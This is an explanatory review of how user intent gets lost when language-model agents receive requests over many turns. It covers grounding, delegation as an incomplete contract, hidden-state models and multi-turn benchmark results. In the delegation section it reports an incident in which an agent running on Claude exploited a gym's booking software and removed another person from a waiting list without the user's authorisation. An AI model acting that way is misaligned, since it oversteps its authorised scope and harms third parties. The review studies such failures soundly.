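# How user intent is communicated to language model agents, and lost, over many turns

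## From answering questions to carrying out delegated tasks

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a great deal of text, that takes in text and produces text in response. Most people first met these models as chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude. A person typed a question, the model produced an answer, and the person decided what to do with it. Increasingly, people give the same models whole jobs, such as repairing a program or arranging a trip, and steer the work with a series of short messages. They rarely write out everything they want at the start. They add some details later, change others along the way, and leave some unstated.

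A user's *intent* is what they want done, including conditions they have not stated, and the *instruction* is what they have told the model. The two seldom match exactly. The mismatch is mostly a nuisance in a chat, but it becomes more serious once the model can send email, delete files or spend money.

### What the model reads at each turn

A chat model has to process the whole conversation again each time the user sends a message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the service is stateless by default, meaning it keeps nothing between requests, so the developer's software sends the full conversation each time. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement for the GPT models. Developers can have OpenAI store the earlier messages, but OpenAI still charges for all of them as input at every new request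 because the model has to process them again. Anthropic also lets developers write the model's earlier replies themselves, and the model continues from these replies even though it never produced them, because the text it receives is its only record of the conversation.

That text is the *context*, everything the model can read when it replies. According to engineers at Anthropic, it includes standing instructions from whoever built the product, the available tools, outside data and the message history. Its maximum size, the context window, is measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory and recommends "compaction" for long conversations, which replaces older material with a shorter version. A condition the user mentioned an hour ago may therefore remain only as a paraphrase, or not at all.

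A *turn* is one message from the user together with the model's reply and any actions it takes. At the tenth turn, the model rereads the first nine, including anything that is now out of date. A request the user has withdrawn stays in the context alongside the one that replaced it, as do the model's early answers, which may be wrong. The context does not include what the user has in mind but has not typed, unless a stored document or an earlier note contains it. The model has to guess what is missing or ask.

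### What turns a model into an agent

An *agent* is a language model that can act through tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives running code, calling outside services and messaging other agents as examples. A developer puts a description of each tool into the context. To use a tool, the model writes text in a fixed format that names the tool and gives the details, such as the restaurant, date and number of guests for a booking. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the context again and writes either another call or a message to the user.

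This loop can run many times within one turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message led to around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred. So a user who writes four messages may get forty actions, most of which the user never mentioned.

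*Delegation* is giving an agent a task to carry out on one's behalf, with some discretion over how. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, argue that this discretion is unavoidable. A request to fix a piece of code does not specify how to fix it, so the agent has to interpret the request, plan the work and choose the actions. The agent also decides what to report back, and the user often learns what happened from the same agent that did the work. In the Claude Code study, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. These figures are estimates, because a second model read the transcripts and assigned each decision to the user or to Claude, but the pattern is what one would expect from delegation.

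An agent's discretion extends only to its *authorisation scope*, the actions the user has stated or clearly implied it may take. The Indian Express reported that an Australian man asked an agent running on Claude to help him up the waiting list for a gym class. By his account, the agent exploited weaknesses in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened and removed another person who was ahead of him on the list. He had delegated the task but had not authorised the agent to do it that way.

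Authorisation scope is also different from what the software will let through. Claude Code by default asks the user to approve each action, and users can switch the approvals off. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, newcomers let everything run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Someone who turns off the prompts has removed a check. It doesn't follow that they would agree to anything the agent might then do. (The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%, so many of them were evidently still watching.)

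### A restaurant request in four messages

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) uses a restaurant search to illustrate how requests develop. A slightly longer version of that example shows how intent, instruction and authorisation scope can differ. Suppose a user wants to have dinner with three friends on Friday.

A user might begin with "find a good restaurant in New York". This request gives a task and a city but leaves out the user's diet, the day, the size of the party, the price and what the user means by "good". If the model can only write text, a wrong guess is easy to correct. It suggests a steakhouse, and the user sends another message. An agent with a booking tool could assume that the user wants to eat at the steakhouse and reserve a table. The user would then have a reservation in their own name, although they had authorised only a search.

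The user then says, "I am vegan." The user was already vegan when making the request, so the intent hasn't changed, and Tack and colleagues accordingly treat a message like this as revealing a detail rather than a change of mind. The agent still doesn't know whether the whole menu must be vegan or one decent vegan dish is enough, or whether the friends eat meat. If it guesses wrong, someone will have a poor meal. If it has already booked the steakhouse, the detail has arrived too late to prevent the mistake, and the agent now has a booking to undo.

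With "make it Brooklyn", the user revises their earlier request. They may have changed their mind, or they may have meant Brooklyn from the start, since it is part of New York, and the wording would be the same either way. The user doesn't repeat that the restaurant must be vegan, which most people would take for granted. A model can miss this by treating the message as a new request. It can also make the opposite mistake and keep offering places in Manhattan because the earlier messages and replies are full of them. If the agent already holds a table in Manhattan, it can probably cancel if it made that booking unasked. If the user made the booking, or if the restaurant charges for cancelling, the agent should ask first.

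The last message, "book it for four", changes the task from finding a restaurant to booking one, while the diet and the borough carry over. It is also the first message to authorise an action outside the chat, but it specifies the booking poorly. "It" could be any of the restaurants on the list, the day is missing, and "four" could mean four people or four o'clock. If the agent guesses wrong, four people could arrive to find a table for two, or a table could sit empty on Friday afternoon and the user may lose a deposit. The user has authorised one booking and, by clear implication, giving the restaurant a name and a telephone number, but not reserving tables at three restaurants to be safe or buying a membership that comes with priority booking.

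An agent can therefore follow the instruction and miss the intent, as with the table at four in the afternoon. It can also serve the intent but overstep its authorisation, as when it uses that membership to get the best vegan table in Brooklyn. In a study by Pochampally and others, cited by Mittal and colleagues, people often regretted delegating when an agent had gone beyond what they meant to permit, even though they rated the outcome a success.

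Booking a restaurant is a task that agents do with relatively little independence. Anthropic's autonomy study scored actions from 1 to 10 for how independently the agent was working. Restaurant reservations scored about 3 or 4, as did minor code changes.

### Why users leave things out

An instruction is *underspecified* when it omits something needed to do what the user wants. Tack and colleagues start from the premise that users rarely specify their intent upfront, and the restaurant request suggests why.

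Users leave out details partly because saying less takes less effort. A complete description of the dinner would fill a paragraph, and much of it would cover points that a sensible helper would get right anyway, such as choosing a place that is open. Users also assume the model has information that it lacks. A friend who hears "somewhere in New York" already knows about the user's diet and roughly what the user can afford. People often talk to a model as they would to that friend, but the model has only the context to go on.

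But sometimes a request lacks a preference because the user hasn't formed it yet. The user may not care about the borough until they see that every restaurant on the first list is an hour from where one of the friends lives. People often discover what they want by seeing something they don't want. A more careful initial request could therefore have included the diet, but not the borough.

Anthropic's autonomy study sampled 500,000 occasions on which users interrupted Claude Code. Users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them and changing the requirements partway through in 5%. This hints that, in programming work, omitted information is a more common problem than changed requirements. However, the 32% also includes corrections of mistakes the agent made on its own, and the 5% excludes users who changed their minds between turns without interrupting.

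Users also delegate so that they don't have to dictate every action, at which point they might as well do the job themselves. Mittal and colleagues open their paper with a complaint, paraphrased from Reddit, from a user whose agent strayed so often that supervising it took several times longer than doing the work themselves.

### How much people delegate

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found that the share of Claude.ai conversations in which users delegate a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August. They counted conversations they labelled "directive", in which the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. A request to translate a letter would qualify, even though it involves no tools. Mittal and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that delegation is growing, but mistakenly attribute them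 to Claude Code rather than Claude.ai, Anthropic's general chat service. Appel and colleagues had also switched to a newer model for the labelling, but they still found a rise when they reran the August data with the older one.

The rise did not last, either. In the January edition of the same series, Anthropic (2026) reported a directive share of 32% for November 2025. It acknowledged that the August figure had overstated the pace of change, but maintained that the underlying trend was towards automation. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) reported that collaborative use of Claude.ai had risen slightly again by February 2026. Meanwhile, programming was moving out of the chat service and into Claude Code and other software that calls the models directly. Percentages from the chat service are therefore a poor measure of delegation, because some of the work that people most readily delegate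 has been moving elsewhere.

Comparing the same kind of work across products is more informative. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) looked at sessions that produced a blog post or article. The median session took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat service and in Cowork, an agent for office work. In Claude Code, the median session contained only one message from a person, although the requests were similar. A user who sends only one message doesn't add anything they left out before seeing the result.

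The heaviest use on record may be at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 agents working interactively with staff put in six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. These figures all come from one company, which makes agents and so is not a typical employer. But anyone who delegates on this scale will have trouble reading all the output, and can easily miss a condition that an agent dropped.

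### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theories of how people convey and misread intent help predict where a request will go wrong, but not how often. To measure that, researchers mostly use simulation. They take a task with a known answer and have a *simulated user*, which is a script or a second language model, present it over several turns, sometimes with revisions. Tack and colleagues arrange each conversation to end on the original task, so they can grade the final answer with the original test. They also give the same model the task in one complete message, so if it scores lower in the conversation, the cause must be how the request was presented. The weakness of this method is that simulated users may not behave like people, and separate evidence is needed to show whether they do.

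Researchers can give an agent tools, decide in advance what it is authorised to do, and test whether it stays within those limits. They usually run these tests in mock environments, where mistakes harm nobody. Developers' published rules are useful for comparison because they describe what a company wants its agents to do.

Logs of real use record what people ask agents to do and how often they push back by correcting, rejecting or interrupting the agent's work. They provide weaker evidence of whether users got what they wanted. Anthropic's researchers could not ask Claude Code users this, so they had to infer it from signs such as passing tests. Users' own reports describe outcomes directly, but people tend to post about an agent when something has gone badly wrong. Mittal and colleagues used the 163,487 Reddit posts they collected to establish the range of failures, and ran a separate study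 of 73 users to estimate how common each one is. A single incident, like the one at the gym, shows only that this kind of incident can happen.

Testing remedies is useful in practice, and it also helps test explanations for why models fail. If a model fails over seven turns but succeeds once someone gathers the user's conditions into one message, it was capable of the task all along.

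## Theories of how intent is conveyed and misread

### Building common ground

When people talk, the listener helps get the message across. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, illustrate this with a real exchange between two people they call Alan and Barbara. Alan asks whether Barbara and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers "no". In Clark and Brennan's view, Alan hadn't managed to ask his question when he first spoke it, but only once he had cleared up what he meant.

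One theory divides each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase the speaker says something, and in the acceptance phase the listener gives evidence of having understood it. This process, which psychologists call grounding, adds to the two people's *common ground*, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. They move on once both believe the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, and some purposes require more understanding than others. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, presumably because one wrong digit would have made the number useless.

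Listeners show that they have understood by nodding or saying "uh huh", by continuing to pay attention, or by doing what should come next, such as answering a question. If that next move doesn't fit, the speaker can see that something has gone wrong and correct it. Any such correction, by either side, is called a *repair*.

Speakers count on listeners' help. According to Clark and Brennan, people try to minimise their combined work, not only their own, and it often takes less work overall to say something rough and let the listener ask questions than to compose a complete description. A user who opens with "find a good restaurant in New York" is doing this, and it works as long as the listener asks about whatever is unclear.

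A user typing to a model can't see a puzzled look, and learns how the model took the request only from its reply. With an agent, that reply may come after dozens of actions, when a repair could mean cancelling a booking. Clark and Brennan expected repairs by the other party to take a great deal of effort in media where the two sides can't respond to each other as they go. They also noted that faults "tend to snowball", so it is better to fix them early.

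In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared how often people and GPT-3.5 acknowledge what someone has said or ask about it. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For each message from the human supporter, teacher or persuader, they had GPT-3.5 write its own message based on the conversation up to that point. On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain an acknowledgement, a follow-up question or a *clarifying question*, which tries to establish what the other person means or wants before going on. Teachers asked clarifying questions in 3.8% of their messages, and the model did so in 0.6%. The model asked none in the other two collections.

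Shaikh and colleagues blamed part of this gap on preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards replies people rate highly. The effect was uneven in one comparison of two versions of the same open model. In the emotional-support conversations, the version with this training asked fewer follow-up questions (16% of messages against 20%) but gave more acknowledgements (19% against 12%).

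Logs of real use show a similar imbalance. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that users clarified something in 6% of their messages and models in only 2%. But people who played the assistant in a separate collection also clarified only 2% of the time. The larger difference was that models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of replies, against 5% for the human assistants. Users also made repairs in 18% of their messages to models, against 3% with people. These rates are rough because the collections covered different tasks and the models are now old, but a long answer full of guesses still leaves the user with more to check than a question would.

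### Delegation as an incomplete contract

Common ground concerns what a message means, but leaves open what someone may do on another person's behalf when the message doesn't cover the situation. Economists and lawyers have long studied this second question as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, traditionally a person.

In theory the two could write a complete contract that specified what to do in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons why people don't. Nobody can foresee everything, writing it all down takes effort, and some conditions are too hard to describe or verify. The parties may also leave a point open because they expect to know more later. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys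 the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The dinner request had the same kinds of gaps.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply *implied terms*. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could mean a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes will ignore the vase.

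The robot represents a system whose developers specified its goal as a numerical reward, whereas a language model follows a user's messages. A language model was trained on a great deal of text about vases and how people feel when someone breaks one, so it can often infer the implied term. But it doesn't face the prospect of paying for the damage or losing work, which helps keep a human worker careful.

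Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds the law of agency, the common law on acting for others. The American *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which Kolt quotes, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and "subject to the principal's control". A human agent must also stay within the authority the principal has given. Authorisation scope applies the same idea to software.

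Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The goal is clear, but the instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform it likes, whether and how often it must report back or ask for consent, and whether it can hand parts of the job to other agents. An agent could therefore understand exactly what the user wants and still not know what it may do.

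Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also use the distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole draw between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (the ability to get one's choice carried out). A user who switches off the approval prompts in a coding agent keeps formal authority but gives up much of their real authority.

Employers keep human agents in line with pay, supervision and penalties. Kolt argues that these methods may work poorly on systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people can't interpret. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of this literature, criticises the approach for relying on common law and leaving out civil, religious and customary law. This objection matters a good deal for deciding who pays when an agent causes harm, but less for explaining why agents misjudge their instructions, since instructions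 have gaps under any legal system.

### Intent as a hidden state

In computer science, a natural way to describe the problem is to treat the user's intent as a hidden state, which the model can't observe and has to infer. Tack and colleagues formalize this in an appendix as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical framework for acting on incomplete information.

At each turn, the hidden state contains the user's current task, its conditions, a record of which conditions the user has revealed, and the answer that would satisfy the user. The user writes a message that reflects what has just changed in this state. The model receives the message and the conversation so far, but never the state, and takes an action. The message and the action join the history, and the state may change before the next turn. A reward measures how well the action fits what the user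 wanted at that turn. In the restaurant conversation, the user reveals part of the state by saying "I am vegan" and may change it by saying "make it Brooklyn".

An ideal reasoner would assign a probability to each possible intent, update the probabilities after every message, and choose the action with the best expected result. Asking a question is one of the available actions. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent is 90% sure "four" means four people, that the user would lose 30 minutes to a wrong booking, and that answering a question would take half a minute. The user would lose three minutes on average if the agent guessed, so it should ask. If the agent were 99.5% sure, the average loss from guessing would be about nine seconds, which is less than the time needed to answer a question, so it should guess.

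Tack and colleagues' experiments score only the final action, so a needless question doesn't lower the score, and neither does an unauthorised booking at the second turn if the final action is right. The framework also assumes that the user has an intent to infer. A user who hasn't yet thought about boroughs has no preference for the model to discover. The contract account fits that case better because it allows both sides to leave a point open and return to it.

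### Splitting success into reading and doing

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, use the hidden-state idea to separate two ways of failing. A model can misread what the user wants, or it can read the user correctly and do the job badly. Their formula is:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Here C is the context, I is a possible intent and R is the response. P(I | C) is the probability that the model settles on a given intent after reading the context, and P(R | I) is the probability that it produces the response once it has settled on that intent. Σ adds up the results for every possible intent.

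If only the correct reading can lead to the right response, the sum reduces to a single multiplication. A model that reads the user correctly 65% of the time and does the job properly in 95% of those cases has a 0.65 × 0.95, or about 62%, chance of success. Doing the job perfectly would raise this only to 65%, while reading the user perfectly would raise it to 95%. The same model would score about 95% on an ordinary test with complete instructions, so the test would not reveal its difficulty in reading users.

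The formula depends on an assumption stated by Liu and colleagues that once the model has identified the intent, the rest of the context doesn't affect how well it does the work. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found some evidence against this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, where they revealed complete requests to models piece by piece. GPT-4o scored 77% when they restated every piece at the end of the conversation, and 91% when they sent the same pieces in one message with no conversation beforehand. The final message contained the whole request both times, so the earlier conversation either made the model misread a complete request or interfered with the work itself. The formula doesn't account for the second possibility.

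### Can a larger model close the gap?

Liu and colleagues argue that neither a larger model nor better training can close the gap on its own.

1. Users compress what they want into short messages, and different intents can produce the same message. Some conditions never reach the context.
2. No model, however large, can recover a condition that the context doesn't contain.
3. When something is missing, a model falls back on what its training makes most likely, which is roughly what the average user would want.
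4. A larger model estimates the average user more accurately. This doesn't help a user who differs from the average, and because developers train on similar data, their models all assume much the same average user.
5. Models of every size should therefore lose a similar share of their performance, and Liu and colleagues report a near-constant loss of about 60% in Laban and colleagues' results.

They conclude that a system needs another source of information, such as a record of the user's past conversations.

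Missing information can make errors unavoidable. If "four" is equally likely to mean four people or four o'clock, even a perfect guesser will be wrong half the time. But Laban and colleagues' benchmark doesn't test this, because a conversation ends only when the model gets the answer right or the user has nothing left to reveal. The model therefore had the whole request by the end of every failed conversation. When models received the same pieces in a single message, they scored about 95% as well as they did on the original wording. Missing information can't by itself explain why they failed at the end.

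Liu and colleagues acknowledge later in their paper that the model usually has the facts in this setting. Their remedy uses a language model to rewrite the conversation as one clear request. It recovers around 20 percentage points, mostly by following general rules such as ignoring the assistant's speculation, and it needs no information about the particular user. This is unsurprising because many of the tasks, such as working out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs, have answers that don't depend on who is asking.

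Missing information may still cause the initial mistake. A model that has seen only the first part of a request may guess the rest, and the guess then stays in the context, where later replies build on it. Laban and colleagues give a similar explanation. But in this account the model also fails to correct its early mistake, and nothing in information theory prevents models from getting better at making such corrections.

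The argument also assumes that the context is fixed, but a model can add to it by asking the user questions. Liu and colleagues respond that users expect an immediate answer, even a provisional one, and that training often penalises evasive replies. This may explain why models seldom ask, and may even justify not asking in a casual chat. However, developers can change how they train a model, so this isn't a limit on what training can achieve.

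The 60% figure appears to be a misreading of the final column of Laban and colleagues' main results table, which ranges from 50.5 to 66.1 and averages 61. They describe the column in the caption as a drop in performance, but its numbers are the percentage of performance that each model kept. GPT-4.1's entry of 61.8, for example, is the average across tasks of its score in the piece-by-piece conversations divided by its score with complete instructions. The average loss is therefore about 39%, as they report in the text.

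Even with the corrected number, strong models lost about as large a share of their scores as many weaker ones. But losses varied a lot around the averages. On tasks that required calls to other software, Command A lost 27% of its score and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 65% on the same requests. If every model were falling back on the same average user, these losses should be more alike. Losses also differed in Liu and colleagues' own runs, where GPT-5.2 lost 48% and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 36%.

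There is also some direct evidence that training helps. Tack and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, fewer than 50 steps of training on arithmetic conversations in which the user's request changes. Its accuracy on such conversations rose from 64% to 76%, without any information about individual users. That is still well below the 95% it scored on single messages, and the result covers only one small model and one kind of task. The effect of model size was less clear. Within the GPT 5.4 family, the smallest version's performance dropped most when requests changed, while the other two did about equally well.

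Liu and colleagues' argument is strongest when a user never mentions a condition and the model never asks about it. A vegan who forgets to say so will get recommendations suited to the average diner, whatever the model's size, unless the model has a record of earlier conversations.

### How misreadings add up

Even a model that usually reads its user correctly can go wrong over a long conversation. Suppose a model reads each turn correctly 95% of the time, and a single uncorrected misreading spoils the task. Its chance of getting through ten turns is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the user or the model repairs four misreadings in five, only 1% of turns leave a lasting error, and the chance rises to about 90%. The table applies these invented rates to other cases.

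| Misreadings repaired | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| Two in five | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| Four in five | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The calculation assumes that a misreading at one turn doesn't affect the chance of another, and that a repair is equally likely at any point. In real conversations, however, errors cluster, partly because the model's mistakes stay in the context. In the ChatGPT conversations that Shaikh and colleagues examined in 2025, the chance that a user's message corrected or rephrased something was 12% at the start, but 30% when the previous message had also done so. Some of this clustering may come from hard tasks or demanding users, rather than from one mistake causing the next.

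If errors cluster, the true figure can be better or worse than the calculated one. If early mistakes make later ones harder to repair, a conversation that starts on the bottom row of the table may end up nearer the middle row. But if the errors fall mostly in a few difficult conversations, more of the others will have none. Suppose the model reads 99% of turns correctly in half of its conversations and 91% in the other half. The average is still 95%, but without repairs about 65% of conversations get through ten turns without a misreading, instead of 60%.

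Some turns also reduce accuracy more than others. Tack and colleagues stretched conversations from four turns to seven by having the user repeat earlier messages, and GPT 5.1's accuracy stayed at about 87%. When the three extra turns instead introduced a new detail, a correction and a change of task, accuracy fell to 82%. Counting the things a user adds or changes would therefore make more sense than counting turns.

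## Simulated conversations in which a fixed request is revealed piece by piece

In the simplest kind of multi-turn request, the user knows from the start what they want, never changes their mind, and takes several messages to say it. Laban and colleagues built their 2025 experiment around this case. Other groups have since reused its design, and the paper won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's code page, *Lost in Conversation*.

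### Cutting a request into pieces

A *sharded instruction* is a complete instruction split into pieces, or shards, which a simulated user reveals over several turns. One of the originals is a school arithmetic problem about a boy called Jay. He makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. Laban and colleagues turned the problem into five shards, which run roughly like this:

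1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is against his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 altogether.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

The first shard always gives the overall goal, and the other shards can come in any order. The detail about the sister doesn't affect the answer, but people mention irrelevant details in conversation too.

GPT-4o split the original instructions into pieces and reworded them. The researchers then ran each instruction ten times in its original wording, ten times with the pieces joined in one message, and ten times with the joined pieces shuffled. They discarded an instruction if either joined version scored below 80% of the original's score, since splitting might have lost information. They also discarded instructions with fewer than three pieces. Two of the researchers reviewed every instruction that remained.

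### How a simulated conversation runs

GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, plays the user. At each turn it reads all the shards and the conversation so far, then reveals at most one shard, choosing the one that fits best and rewording it lightly. For example, if the tested model asks whether any snowballs melt, the simulated user should reply with the melting rate. The tested model is given necessary background, such as the layout of a database, but is not told that the details will arrive gradually.

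GPT-4o-mini also sorts each reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempt at a full answer. If the reply contains an attempt, GPT-4o-mini extracts the answer, such as a number or a block of code, and the original benchmark's scorer marks it. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the user has no shards left. If the model answers "three hours" after the fourth shard, for example, the scorer marks this wrong and the user goes on to mention the melting, usually without commenting on the mistake.

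Each conversation gets the score of its best attempt, so the model has several tries instead of the one an ordinary test allows, and a wrong early guess does not in itself lower its score. Laban and colleagues checked several hundred conversations by hand and found errors by the simulated user, the classifier or the answer extractor in fewer than 5%, and errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%.

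The simulations used six tasks. Four have right or wrong answers: writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands that call other software, and solving school arithmetic problems. The other two, captioning a table and summarising about 20 documents with citations, are scored from 0 to 100. In those two, the model has to answer at every turn, and simulating the user doesn't require a language model.

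### Ruling out the wording

The experiment compares three conditions. In the *full* condition, the model gets the original instruction in one message. In the *concatenated* condition, it gets all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list. In the *sharded* condition, it gets the shards over several turns.

The concatenated condition tests the effect of rewording alone by giving models all the shards at once in a bulleted list. If the rewording had lost information or confused the models, they would have struggled with the list too. On average, they kept 95.1% of their performance on the original request with the list, but only about 61% when the same shards came one at a time. So most of the loss comes from spreading the request over a conversation.

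The researchers' filter accounts for some of that 95.1%, since it had already removed the instructions that lost the most performance when their pieces were joined. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how well models cope with rewording in general, but the filter doesn't weaken the comparison, which only has to rule out rewording for the instructions they kept. Three of the weaker models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B and Claude 3 Haiku) kept only 86% to 92% of their performance, so the wording explains a little of their loss.

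### Measuring good runs and bad runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. Laban and colleagues therefore ran each instruction ten times per model in each condition. From the ten scores they calculated three measures:

- *Average performance* is the mean of the ten scores.
- *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile, or roughly the score in a good run.
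- *Unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or roughly the gap between a good run and a bad one.

Here is an invented example for one instruction with graded scores.

| Condition | Ten scores, lowest to highest | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 80, 80, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95 | 89 | 95 | 15 |
| Sharded | 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 90 | 55 | 90 | 70 |

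The average falls by 38%, but aptitude falls only from 95 to 90. Users would notice almost no difference in a good run, but a bad run would give them a nearly useless result.

Aptitude and unreliability are cruder measures when an answer can only be right or wrong. A model that solves a problem in two runs out of ten and one that solves it in eight both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100 on that problem. Aptitude therefore stays high as long as the model succeeds occasionally. If it falls only slightly, the model can still solve most of the problems sometimes, but it may solve them much less often than before.

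### Results for 15 models

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on 600 instructions in more than 200,000 simulated conversations, at a cost of about $5,000. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, which runs on an ordinary computer, to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best available in early 2025. Average performance was 39% lower in the sharded condition than in the full condition. For each task, the table shows the average of their published scores across the models.

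| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Loss from full to sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 | 30% |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 | 59% |
| Calls to other software | 90 | 89 | 51 | 44% |
| Arithmetic | 87 | 86 | 60 | 31% |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 | 32% |
| Summaries | 22 | 21 | 14 | 36% |

Nearly every model did worse on every task. The one exception is tiny: Command A's score for table captions went from 27.7 to 27.9.

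Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 points to 50. For GPT-4.1, a typical strong model, scores on good runs dropped from 82 to 71 and scores on bad runs from 68 to 24. More capable models were also more consistent when given complete instructions, but that advantage mostly disappeared in sharded conversations.

Laban and colleagues also give two other numbers for the overall loss. Their introduction describes a 25-point drop, from 90% to 65%, which is only 28% in relative terms and so can't be the same result as the 39%. The scores in the table above, averaged over the six tasks, fall from about 66 to 39, a loss of 26 points or 40%. (The published 39% is the average of each model's relative loss.) The 25-point drop is therefore about right, but 90% and 65% are not the overall averages. The opening figure of the May 2025 preprint shows a loss of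 35%. The same figure in the conference version shows 39%, so the 35% was probably left over from an earlier draft.

### Two messages are enough

Many people would give most of the details of a request at once, so breaking it into five or six small pieces may seem unfair. Laban and colleagues therefore took 31 instructions that each had eight shards and regrouped the same content into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with everything in one message and 49 with two pieces.

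They conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there is more than one, but their results only partly support this. GPT-4o's unreliability increased most at two pieces but kept rising, to 71 points with eight, so a user who sent two messages was still better off than one who sent eight. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability rose from 32 points with one message to 45 with two pieces and 65 with three, then fell to between 53 and 59 with more. These instructions were also more complicated than most of the others, which typically had three to five pieces, so a simpler request might still be handled reliably when split in two.

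The loss also depends on how much later parts of the task change the work already done. In a separate test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document that arrived two sentences at a time. Neither model did noticeably worse than when it got the whole document at once. A translator can mostly leave the earlier sentences alone when new ones arrive, whereas the melting rate in the snowball problem changes the entire answer. Most conditions in a delegated task are probably more like the melting rate. If the user of a booking agent mentions late in the conversation that one guest uses a wheelchair, the whole list of restaurants has to change.

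### Less randomness and more reasoning

If randomness in word choice causes the bad runs, reducing it should help. Developers can do this by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random each word choice is. With complete instructions, lowering GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0 cut its unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In sharded conversations, Laban and colleagues set both the model and the simulated user to 0, and unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 29.7. Commercial models still vary slightly at temperature 0. Over several turns, one different word near the start can change the model's reply, then the user's next message, and eventually the answer.

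Two of the 15 models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they reply. Their performance fell by 36% and 39%, about as much as the other models', although reasoning first might be expected to help a model notice that information is missing or that an earlier answer no longer fits. Their replies were also 33% longer on average, which Laban and colleagues suggest left more room for unfounded assumptions.

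### Four explanations for the failures

Laban and colleagues propose four causes and look for each in the conversations they had already simulated. This approach can show that a behavior correlates with failure, but not easily that it causes the failure.

**Models answer too early.** A model that answers before it has the details has to invent them. On the Python and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 31 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64 when it came in the last fifth. On the other four tasks, the models nearly always answered at the first turn, so early and late attempts couldn't be compared.

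This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of waiting. A correct answer ends the conversation, so a successful first attempt always comes in the last turn. The researchers describe their categories as fractions of the turns in a conversation. If they mean the turns that actually took place, every successful first attempt counts as late, however few shards the model had seen.

**Models build on their earlier wrong answers.** Suppose a model answers "three hours" before Jay's friend mentions the melting. The model should then start again, but it might instead adjust the old answer by calculating that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and take another 1.2 hours to replace, for a total of 4.2 hours. This looks careful but is wrong, because the snowballs keep melting during the extra 1.2 hours.

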